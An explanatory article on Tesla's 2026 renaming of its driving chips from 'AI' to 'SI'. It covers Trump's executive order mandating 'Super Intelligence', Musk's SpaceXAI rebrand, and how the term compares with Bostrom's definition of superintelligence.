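# Tesla's change from "AI" to "SI" in the names of its chips (2026)

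## Tesla's chips, their earlier names and the meaning of "superintelligence"

Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, designs its own chips for the driving computers in its cars. In autumn 2026 it began replacing "AI" (artificial intelligence) with "SI" ("Super Intelligence") in the names of those chips, so AI4, AI5 and AI6 became SI4, SI5 and SI6. The change came after a 29 September executive order in which President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and after Musk's announcement on 4 October that SpaceXAI, the AI arm of his rocket company, would become SpaceXSI.

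Tesla has confirmed only some of this, and the computer's new name is better supported than the chips' new names. IT之家's *弃用AI改称SI* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, says that by 28 October Tesla had put the name "SI Computer" into its owner's manuals for the Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck but had not announced any renaming. The chip names SI4, SI5 and SI6 come from presentation slides. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, published on 6 November, treats the slides as Tesla's own roadmap, while 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026), a Chinese retelling of that article, at one point calls them "purported" Tesla slides. Musk kept using the old names. He wrote "AI4" in a reply on the social network X on 22 November, and IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026), a report of 6 December on Tesla's shareholder meeting, still quotes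 him talking about AI4.

### From camera image to driving decision

The current car computer, AI4, holds two custom chips. According to IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026), each chip has three neural-network accelerators, circuits that do neural-network arithmetic faster than a general-purpose processor can. Reporters also use "accelerator" for the whole chip. The computer's main jobs are to interpret the camera images, plan a path and control the vehicle, all in real time.

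A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, determine its output for any given input. In a Tesla, the input is video. According to pharath's notes on the company's 2021 AI Day presentation, each image in an early version of the system measured 1280 by 960 pixels, each pixel value was a 12-bit whole number, and images arrived about 36 times a second. One camera therefore supplied about 44 million pixel values a second. The front cameras that came with AI4 have a resolution of 2896 by 1876, according to Singh's *How to Check If Your Tesla Has Hardware 3 (HW3)*. That is more than four times as many pixels per image.

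The pixel values first go through a backbone, a network that picks out useful patterns in an image. Tesla used a residual network, a stack of blocks in which each block adds its result to its input so that information is not lost across many layers. Tesla chose a family of these networks called RegNets, which let its engineers trade accuracy against latency, the delay between receiving an image and producing a result. A car at motorway speed travels about a metre between two images, so a slightly more accurate result may be worse if it arrives late. Further layers used the backbone's output to build parts of what Tesla's engineers called the "vector space", a numerical model of the scene around the car.

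Tesla's programmers used to write by hand most of the rules that turned a model of the scene into a driving decision. In spring 2024, Singh reports, Tesla removed the vast majority of that code from "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), its driver-assistance software, and switched to end-to-end networks, whose learned parameters link the camera images directly to the controls. Neural networks then operated the brake and the accelerator for the first time. Customers' cars still need active supervision by the driver and are not fully autonomous, according to Tesla's support page *AI Computer Installations*.

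All of this is inference, which means running a trained network to get an output. The parameters are set earlier, during training, and stay fixed while the car drives. In a simple form of training, engineers feed the network recorded driving, measure how far its output is from what a good driver did, and adjust every parameter slightly to shrink the gap. They repeat this over a very large number of examples. Tesla gathers the examples from its customers' cars and trains the network in data centres.

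Training and inference call for different hardware. In an interview with the investor Ron Baron, Musk said that Tesla would keep using Nvidia's chips for training but needed its own inference chips for cars and robots. 吴 (2026) explains in *马斯克最新访谈* that a data centre can pool large processors and draw a lot of power, while a chip in a car has to be cheap, safe and energy-efficient, and has to respond immediately.

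Tesla does not strictly separate training chips from inference chips. It has used car computers in training and plans to put AI5 chips into training systems as well as into Optimus, its humanoid robot. But its chip names still reflect the distinction. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), a Russian report on the November roadmap, lists the SI chips as the inference line and Dojo 3, which kept its name, as the training chip. If Tesla had wanted to reserve "Super Intelligence" for the hardware closest to building more capable AI, the training chip would have been the more natural choice.

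### TOPS, and why the number format matters

Chip makers usually state the speed of such hardware in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. Tesla's official figure for HW3, the generation before AI4, is 72 TOPS, according to 快科技. At 36 images a second, a new image arrives about every 28 milliseconds. In that time, a 72-TOPS chip can do at most two trillion operations for all the cameras combined. Real software gets fewer because the circuits spend part of their time waiting for data from memory.

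A TOPS figure also depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Four bits can represent 16 different values and eight bits can represent 256. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so the same area of silicon can process more of them per second, but they are less precise. Some networks work almost as well with four-bit numbers as with longer ones, while others make more mistakes.

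A chip's rated speed can vary greatly with the number format. 快科技 gives the inference speed of Nvidia's Rubin processor as 50 petaflops in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, and 17.5 petaflops in six-bit or eight-bit formats. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second on floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, so Rubin's speed is 50,000 trillion or 17,500 trillion operations per second, depending on the format. A competitor that advertised 30,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second) without naming a format could be much faster or much slower than Rubin.

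Tesla has published no absolute speed for AI4. The available figures are multiples of HW3's speed that go back to remarks by Musk, and they vary. Singh puts AI4 at three to five times the speed of HW3, while 快科技 puts it at three to eight times. Any TOPS figure for AI4 or its successors based on those multiples is an estimate with a wide range, and it is also unclear which format the figure applies to.

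### HW, then AI

Tesla first named its driving computers "HW", for hardware, followed by a version number. HW2.0 was a Tesla module based on Nvidia's Drive PX2 system and worked with eight cameras, according to TeslaTap, a site for Tesla owners. HW2.5 was a small revision, mainly to add redundancy in case a part failed. HW3 was the first to use a chip that Tesla designed itself. HW4 followed in early 2023.

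Tesla's switch from "HW" to "AI" began with HW5, a chip generation that had not yet been released. On 20 June 2024 Musk wrote on X that HW5 "has been renamed to AI5", as Klender (2024) reported on the news site Teslarati. In the same post he still called the computer in current cars HW4. On 23 July 2024 he wrote that Tesla was changing that computer's name "from Hardware 4 (HW4) to Artificial Intelligence 4 (AI4)", a post that Tesla North's *Tesla Renaming HW4 AI Computer to AI4, Shares Pics of Dojo 1* (2024) reproduced. Software update 2024.38 then displayed the new name on the screens of Hardware 4 cars, Notebookcheck reported. These cars had been on the road for more than a year and their hardware had not changed, so "SI4", which appeared in 2026, was the third name for the same chip.

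Musk gave no reason in his post for the move to "AI". IT之家 reports that the new name better reflected Tesla's optimisation of the hardware for AI tasks, and that HW3 kept its name because Tesla had not originally designed it around such tasks. The explanation for HW3 is hard to accept, because TeslaTap labels its circuit board a "Neural Net Processor Board", and running neural networks is an AI task. Tesla also later dropped the distinction. Its support page applies the term "AI computer" to the whole line and offers some owners of versions 2.0 and 2.5 a free upgrade to "Full Self-Driving computer 3.0". A simpler reading is that "AI" had become the more attractive word by 2024. No source proves this, but it fits the order of events, in which Tesla first gave the name to an unreleased product and then renamed the older one to match.

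The whole computer has had a separate series of names. When update 2024.38 came out, Singh found the version number listed under "Autopilot computer", while other sources and Tesla's own text used "FSD computer". In update 2026.2.9, Tesla renamed "FSD Computer" to "AI Computer". According to the release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.1*, the change "does not change the way your features behave". EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* (1 March 2026) interpreted it as part of a push to identify Tesla as an AI company. The manuals replaced "AI Computer" with "SI Computer" after barely eight months.

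The chip and the computer share a number, so they are easy to confuse. IT之家 reports that AI4 has about 32 gigabytes of memory, while 快科技 gives an estimated 16 gigabytes for SI4. The larger figure is most likely for the computer and the smaller one for one of its two chips.

### What "superintelligence" means

Using "AI" in a chip's name was a modest claim, because researchers have used "artificial intelligence" since the 1950s for almost any program that does something for which people need intelligence, including a network that recognises stop signs. "Superintelligence", written as one word, has a much narrower meaning.

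The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because these activities include designing machines, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human engineer could. That machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A machine that surpassed people only at chess or driving would not start this process.

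The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now standard definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Elsewhere in the book he compares such an intellect with the best human minds, which sets the bar far above the average person. Most relevant to a driving chip, he denies that the chess program Deep Fritz is a superintelligence, even though it plays better than people do, because it is clever only within chess. When he means great ability in a single field, he names the field, as in "engineering superintelligence".

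Musk's claim for AI4 is of this limited kind. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his reply of 22 November, in which he said that cars would stay with AI4 because "That's enough to solve superhuman driving". Even if a car with an AI4 computer came to drive far more safely than any human, it would still be unable to draft a contract or find a flaw in a proof. Like Deep Fritz, it would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

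Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, covers a similar range of abilities to superintelligence but at a lower level. The term has no agreed definition, but most writers use it for a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as people do it. Bostrom's nearest equivalent is "human-level machine intelligence", which could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine that could replace a competent accountant, nurse and programmer would be a strong candidate for AGI, but it would be superintelligent only if it were also far better than the best people in those professions. Bostrom thought the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, which is one reason people often conflate the two terms.

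These definitions are about what a whole system can do. Bostrom leaves open what the system is made of, so a component can't be classed as superintelligent or not on its own. In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla was using its car computers for training alongside Nvidia processors, and he put the numbers at about 40,000 AI4 computers and about 90,000 H100 chips. If a cluster like that one day ran a system that outdid the best human minds in nearly every field, the system would be superintelligent, and each AI4 computer would be doing a small share of the arithmetic. If one of those computers were moved to a Model Y and given the usual software, the same circuits would be used to follow lanes and stop at red lights.

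## The US government's order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the US government's official term for artificial intelligence by executive order on 29 September 2026, about a month before reporters noticed the first SI name in Tesla's manuals. An executive order can change what federal officials write, but it cannot amend a law passed by Congress. This one also left states and companies free to call the technology what they liked.

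### From speech to order in a week

Trump proposed the name on 22 September in a speech to the UN General Assembly. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported the same day that Trump wanted the term in official documents.

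"Artificial" can mean fake, as in artificial flowers, or real but made by people, as in artificial light. Trump's complaint applies only to the first meaning. "It is not fake. It's actually amazing," he said, as quoted in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). The White House made a similar objection in the *Fact Sheet* (2026) it issued with the order, saying, as Stanciuc reports, that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. The name's origin gives this objection some support. It comes from John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, which started from the conjecture that a machine could "simulate" every feature of intelligence. But the objection is only a reason to drop "artificial", and replacing it with "machine intelligence", the term Bostrom uses, would have met the objection without adding "super".

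Trump next asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, Stanciuc reports, and the order cites no other consultation. The poll is poor evidence that the public wanted a change, because neither option kept the existing name and the voters were Trump's followers. It probably had little effect on the decision either, since Walker reports that Trump announced his plan for official documents on the day of the speech, and Stanciuc places the poll after the speech.

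On 29 September, Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders to discuss the risks of AI. He signed the order hours later, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The White House posted it that day as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It is Executive Order 14434, according to Mills and *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), which the law firm Wiley wrote for its clients.

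### What agencies have to write

The order requires executive departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials. Wiley notes that this applies only to future documents and only to the "maximum extent permitted by law". Stanciuc adds that, where the order does apply, the government will no longer recognise the old terms. That clause can't have much practical effect, because an agency could hardly reject a letter for mentioning "AI" when the statutes the agency carries out use the same term.

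Existing statutes, regulations, contracts, grants, presidential actions and technical documents keep their wording. An agency that signed a contract for "AI services" in 2025 does not have to reissue it, but a press release about the next such contract should say "SI". Some new documents will need both terms. An official who reports on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, for instance, has to use the Act's official name.

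Wiley expects the new term to spread to guidance, policy statements and agencies' invitations to bid for work. By 2 October, three days after the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term. "SI" already has another meaning at NIST, which also looks after American use of the metric system. "SI" has been that system's official short name since 1960.

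### A new name for the same legal category

Trump gave a second reason in the order itself, and this one does concern the word "super". According to a passage quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a Newsweek article (Giella, 2026), today's frontier systems (the most capable ones) "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and, as they improve, increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". On its own, this passage might suggest that the government would use the new term only for the strongest systems and keep calling the rest AI.

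The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. From 29 September, "SI" in federal documents therefore covered exactly what "AI" had covered in federal law the day before.

That section of the existing law defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It contains no test of how well a system performs and no comparison with people. A spam filter qualifies, because people set its objective of separating junk from wanted mail, and its predictions about which messages are junk affect a virtual environment by changing which folder they go to. Deep Fritz, the chess program that fell short of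 Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, also qualifies, because it chooses moves to win.

Tesla's driving software fits the definition closely. The section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, also describes how such systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to work out options. A Tesla follows the same steps to get from camera images to a path. "Full Self-Driving" is therefore Super Intelligence in the federal sense, and would have been in 2021 if the term had existed then. The chip is harder to classify because the law describes a whole system and a chip is one part of it, but the answer would be the same for "AI chip" as for "SI chip".

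Wiley likewise concludes that the order as a whole changed federal terminology but not which technologies federal law covers, and that only an Act of Congress could change that coverage.

The change causes a practical problem because federal writers now call all AI "Super Intelligence", which differs from "superintelligence" only by a space and capital letters and sounds the same when spoken. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on Congress in the first week of December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders meant machines far more capable than people, but a ban on "Super Intelligence" as the order defines it would also cover spam filters and lane-keeping. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, also used the older meaning when he doubted that humanity could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

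### The definition due on 28 November

The borrowed definition was meant to be temporary. The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose wording for a federal definition of SI that Congress could enact. He also had to advise on whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the definition of AI in section 9401(3), as Mills reports.

How Congress defines "Super Intelligence" matters more than the change of name. If Congress only replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in existing law, the law would cover the same systems. If it added a threshold of ability, SI would cover fewer systems than AI, and might exclude a system that only drives cars. Congress would then have to decide what happened to programmes and duties that depend on the broader term.

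Kratsios had outlined some of his thinking to the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. He presented the technology as a source of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that could hold back innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. Wiley thinks these points will probably form the basis of any new definition, and expects them to shape related changes to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research. But they are policy aims, and a drafter couldn't use them to determine which systems count as SI.

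The 60 days ended on 28 November, and it is unclear what Kratsios delivered. A draft of this kind can stay inside the White House until the president sends it to Congress, so silence after the deadline is weak evidence either way. On 6 December, Giella still used the definition in section 9401(3) for the federal term.

Any proposal would face opposition in Congress. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed in a post on X that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI". He made an exception only for frontier language models that have met, or nearly met, what he called the "high bar" of superintelligence. The order, by contrast, applies the term to all AI systems.

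### Companies were free to keep "AI"

Every duty that Wiley lists falls on the executive branch, so Tesla, like any other carmaker, could have kept printing "AI Computer" in its manuals without breaking the order.

The order can still affect companies indirectly. A company that sells to the government will read "SI" in federal invitations to bid and may copy the term into its offers. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, is a large federal contractor. Tesla has less reason to adopt the term, because its driving chips go into its own cars and robots. "AI" also remains the standard term outside the federal government. Mills mentions the European Union's AI Act, the international standards bodies and the American state legislatures. Wiley warns of a growing gap between federal language and the language of companies' compliance programmes.

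On 30 September, the day after Trump's order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Those agencies include the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, so Tesla has to deal with both the federal government's "SI" and the state's "AI".

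Trump also applied pressure that had no legal force. On 8 October he wrote on Truth Social that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). An executive who depended on the president's goodwill might have taken that seriously. Musk had announced the renaming of SpaceXAI four days earlier, so the post cannot explain it. Reports of the "SI Computer" in Tesla's manuals came about three weeks after the post, which could have influenced that change, but nothing shows that it did.

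### The accord that Musk signed

The technology leaders who visited the White House on 29 September also had their own document to sign, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House presented it with the order, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump posted pages on Truth Social that carried his signature and those of six executives. The executives' signatures almost certainly belong to the accord, although Stanciuc describes the pages as part of the order. An executive order needs only the president's signature, and Compton (2026) treats the accord as a separate document in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

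Besides Musk, the signatories were Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Stanciuc and Mills both list Musk under xAI, the older name of his AI company, and neither mentions Tesla.

According to Mills, the executives committed their companies by signing to internal controls on frontier models and to procedures for monitoring those models and fixing problems. Independent outsiders are to assess the procedures, and company boards are to oversee the risks, including those to cybersecurity and biosecurity (protection against dangerous biological agents). The outsiders would be assessing how a company manages its models, so a favourable assessment would not show that a particular model is safe.

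Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but unlike a constitution, it has no legal means of enforcement. If a signatory stopped its outside assessments, no regulator could fine it under the accord. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) calls it a voluntary framework for self-regulation. This is consistent with Robles's report that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

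The commitments that Mills lists are about frontier models and the companies that build them. They have little to do with a driving chip, and none of them concerns what a company calls its products. The accord matters to the history of Tesla's names mainly because of its title. Musk signed a document about "Super Intelligence" five days before he announced that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

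The White House also used the new term when it named a group of senior officials the "Super Intelligence Force". News of the group came on 4 October, the same day as Musk's announcement. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

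The Force has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and decide how the federal government should respond. If that period began with the announcement, it ends at the start of February 2027. *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, a TechRadar opinion piece of 7 October, says the Force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and that it will review how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The piece describes the group as a response to lawmakers, and even some AI executives, who wanted stronger safeguards.

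This work could eventually affect companies more than the September order does, because a review of how they report hacks may lead to new reporting rules. Giella credits a "Super Intelligence Task Force" under Clayton with recent guidance on AI compliance. But the announcement she links to is from the Department of Justice and names a Justice Department task force in its title, so a different body may have produced the guidance.

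### How far agencies had complied by December

The White House was slow to follow its own rule. Raw Story, citing Axios, wrote that Trump's staff were still using "AI" when he published his "enemy" post on 8 October. The web page with the text of the order also has menu links labelled "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov".

Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the government, including the Pentagon, had adopted the new term by 18 November, although some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate. The White House has put the name on new projects, including a competition for children to explore the technology. Trump was still arguing for the term on 4 December, when he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," and added, "Sometimes it might be too super."

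Giella judged on 6 December that officials had "been mostly compliant" but that the change had caused confusion, as Trump's earlier renaming of the Gulf of Mexico and the Department of Defense had. Her evidence is a handful of web pages, which can show that lapses occurred but not how common they were.

Her State Department example is the clearer one. The department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". Further down, the page uses "AI" four times. The order covers websites, and no statute or old contract explains the wording.

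It is less clear that the Department of Energy failed to follow the order. It announced new awards in its Genesis Mission, a research programme, to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 Office of Science projects in the announcement have "AI" in their names. One is "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", or MAESTRO. The researchers who apply for the money usually choose these names, and the order does not bind researchers outside the government. To comply fully, the department would have had to rename other people's projects.

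## Musk's adoption of the term and the renaming of SpaceXAI

Elon Musk adopted the term "Super Intelligence" on 4 October 2026, five days after the September order and about a month before the SI chip names appeared in Tesla's roadmap. He almost certainly got the term from Trump. His reason for adopting it is less clear, because he said only that it was "better". By late October SpaceX had confirmed only one new name, for a division in its accounts.

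### The posts of 4 October

Early that Sunday, Musk wrote on X, "No more AI / SI / It's better". *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (Frank, 2026) reproduces this as a single three-line post, while *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time* (Lange, 2026) describes a string of posts. Lange reports that Musk then declared SpaceX to be "a super intelligence company". Someone on X wanted to know if the AI unit would now take the name SpaceXSI, and Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change."

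The reply was a promise about only the unit that makes the chatbot Grok, while the declaration covered all of SpaceX, including its rockets and its satellite internet service, Starlink. Musk did not explain what he meant. In the sense of the September order, any company that builds AI systems is a super intelligence company, so the declaration would be true but unremarkable. In Bostrom's much narrower sense, it would mean that SpaceX had built, or was trying to build, a superintelligence.

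Musk gave no timetable or further details, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and SpaceXAI did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment. According to Lange, Musk also did not say whether SpaceXSI would be a legal name or only a brand, whether the @SpaceXAI account name would change, or what would happen to Grok. SpaceX had issued no formal announcement by that morning. Lange considers this a governance problem for a listed company worth about $1.34 trillion.

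### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Musk founded the unit as xAI in March 2023 with 11 researchers. Its legal name was X.AI Corp., according to Quartz, and in March 2025 it bought X Corp., which ran the social network X. SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, which put Grok, X and Starlink under one owner. Musk argued for the deal by saying that "space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale" (Fortune, 2026).

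In May, Musk dropped the name xAI much as he later dropped SpaceXAI. When a user on X called SpaceX's new partnership with Anthropic a smart move for "SpaceX/xAI", Musk replied that xAI would cease to be a separate company and "it will just be SpaceXAI, the AI products from SpaceX". Republic World's *Musk Says xAI Will Be Dissolved as Separate Company* noted that SpaceX's website did not mention SpaceXAI at the time. SpaceX retired the xAI brand on 6 July. It introduced a new logo and renamed the unit's X account @SpaceXAI, according to *xAI Becomes SpaceXAI as Musk Completes the Rebrand* on the news site it-daily.

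SpaceXSI would therefore be the unit's third brand name, and adopting it would be the unit's second rebranding in 2026, although Lange counts three renamings in the headline. The name SpaceXAI was less than three months old on 4 October, so SpaceX had little public recognition to lose by giving it up.

### What SpaceX had changed by late October

On 5 October the unit's website and X account still used the old name, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). TechSpot doubted that the change would happen and recalled the cage fight with Mark Zuckerberg that Musk announced but never held. A closer comparison is Musk's reply in May, in which he also promised a new name for the same unit. SpaceX made that change about two months later.

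The first confirmed change came on 20 October, with SpaceX's third-quarter results. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that the company had renamed its AI segment, a part of the business for which it publishes separate figures, "Super Intelligence". SpaceX's securities filing also gave the new name, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). A company is legally answerable for what it puts in such a filing, so this was a more deliberate step than a post on X.

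The change differed from the one Musk had promised, because the segment is called "Super Intelligence" rather than "SpaceXSI". It also covers much more than the development of AI models. Of its $7.56 billion in revenue for the quarter, $538 million came from advertising. The other $7.02 billion came from "solutions and infrastructure", which includes renting computing capacity to companies including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX had counted advertising on X as AI revenue in the previous quarter too, so the segment's label was already loose before the name changed.

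Gerut still calls the chatbot Grok and the social network X. Neither her article nor the EconoTimes article mentions a new legal name or uses the name SpaceXSI.

### Whether Musk simply preferred the word

Musk explained the change by saying that "SI" is better than "AI", and he may have meant it. Trump had been arguing for two weeks that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and Musk could have heard the argument and agreed. Musk also changes names readily and seems to need little reason to do so. He renamed Twitter to X in 2023 and Tesla's HW4 to AI4 a year later.

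Musk's earlier choices suggest that he had no long-standing preference for "Super Intelligence". He has known the word "superintelligence" since at least 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter, but he still chose "AI" for xAI in 2023, for Tesla's chips in 2024 and for SpaceXAI in May 2026. If he came to prefer "Super Intelligence" on its merits, he did so in the few months between the SpaceXAI announcement and 4 October.

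Musk did not use the new term consistently afterwards either. On 22 November, seven weeks after "No more AI", he still wrote "AI4" when discussing Tesla's cars. This suggests that he did not feel strongly about the difference, though it may just have been habit.

### The evidence that he was following Trump

News reports agreed in linking Musk's decision to Trump, but differed in how confidently they did so. Reuters wrote that the renaming followed Trump's push for the term, which strictly describes only the order of events. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) used the same word. Lange wrote that the "trigger came from Washington", and TechSpot that the change "all stems from" Trump's call to rename the technology. Frank was the most definite, saying that SpaceXAI was changing its name because Trump had asked technology companies to adopt the term.

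None of them quotes Musk as saying that Trump was his reason, so the connection is an inference. Frank's version also needs qualifying, because the September order applies only to federal agencies. The nearest thing to a public request before 4 October was Trump's remark in a speech to the UN, quoted by Reuters, that all United States documents "and hopefully the world's" would change to the new term.

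The inference is still a good one, because both the timing and the abbreviation support it. People who write about superintelligence usually shorten it to "ASI", for "artificial superintelligence", but Musk adopted "SI", the short form that Trump's order prescribes. He is unlikely to have arrived at the same two letters independently within a week.

Musk had also used them at the White House on 29 September, the day of the order. Speaking to reporters, he referred to the "positive benefits of A.I. … S.I., pardon me", as Lange reports. A photograph from that day, which Reuters ran with its story, shows Trump listening while Musk answers a question outside the West Wing. The slip suggests that "AI" still came naturally to Musk, and the correction suggests that he knew which term the president wanted, though he may have been joking. Either way, he got the new term from Trump and was using it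 five days before he applied it to his own company.

This establishes where the term came from, but not what Musk hoped to gain by adopting it. Reporters and investors have pointed to two interests he had in October 2026: the government's goodwill and SpaceX's share price.

### SpaceX's dependence on the government

The federal government is both a customer of SpaceX and one of its regulators. SpaceX's business in the second quarter of 2026 included two Space Force awards for low-orbit satellite networks, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as being for communications and sensing. In the same quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the use of radio frequencies, let SpaceX take over EchoStar's licences for 65 megahertz of American spectrum.

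Another such decision was ahead when Musk changed the name. Gerut reports that SpaceX agreed in October to buy a nationwide set of licences in the 800-megahertz band from the investment firm Grain Management, to improve its Starlink Mobile phone service indoors. The price was $8 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal. The purchase needs approval from the FCC, whose members the president appoints, so SpaceX has an interest in staying on good terms with him.

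Musk had also seen what a quarrel with Trump could put at risk. In the first months of Trump's second term, he led the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's effort to cut federal spending. As Musk stepped back from that work in 2025, Trump called him a great patriot and praised his companies from Starlink to Tesla, Teslarati reported. The two fell out publicly in June over Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", a tax and spending law that Musk opposed because it would add to the federal deficit.

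Trump threatened to end Musk's subsidies and government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX to decommission Dragon spacecraft*. Astronauts who had arrived in a SpaceX capsule were on the station at the time. MPR News (2025) said it was unclear whether Musk was serious, and he appeared to back down later that day. An analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the broadcaster that SpaceX's competitors would need some time to catch up, so the president and Musk would "have to find a way to get along".

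They did not do so at once. Musk then founded the America Party, which he said would focus on congressional races in 2025 and 2026, and he criticised both main parties over the national debt, as Teslarati reported. By September 2026 he was back at the White House, signing the accord on Super Intelligence and standing beside Trump in front of reporters.

This history is weak evidence that Musk renamed SpaceXAI to please Trump, though it does suggest a motive, since Trump had once threatened his contracts. SpaceX also depended on federal contracts in June 2025, and Musk attacked Trump anyway. NASA depended on SpaceX too, because it had no quick replacement for Dragon. A commercial interest in good relations is therefore a poor predictor of Musk's behavior from month to month. There is also no evidence that any official asked him to rename SpaceXAI, or that SpaceX received anything in return.

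### SpaceX's share price

SpaceX went public in June 2026. It told investors in its offering documents that most of its value would come from AI, not rockets, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. A more impressive name for the AI business might help sell that idea. "SpaceX is a super intelligence company" reads like a short version of the same pitch, and revenue figures gave it some support. The AI segment produced about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and slightly more than half in the third, which had just ended.

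SpaceX had practical reasons to keep investors enthusiastic that autumn. Its first results as a listed company, in August, had sent the stock down 11%. After the next results, early investors would be free to sell roughly 900 million more shares, a block that Fortune (2026) described as larger than the whole initial offering. Those shares were worth about $157 billion at the price Lange gives for 6 October, and a sale on that scale could push the price down unless there were enough buyers. SpaceX also invested $19.6 billion in the third quarter, far more than its operating profit of $2.79 billion. Analysts expected its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, Gerut reports, so it would need lenders' confidence too.

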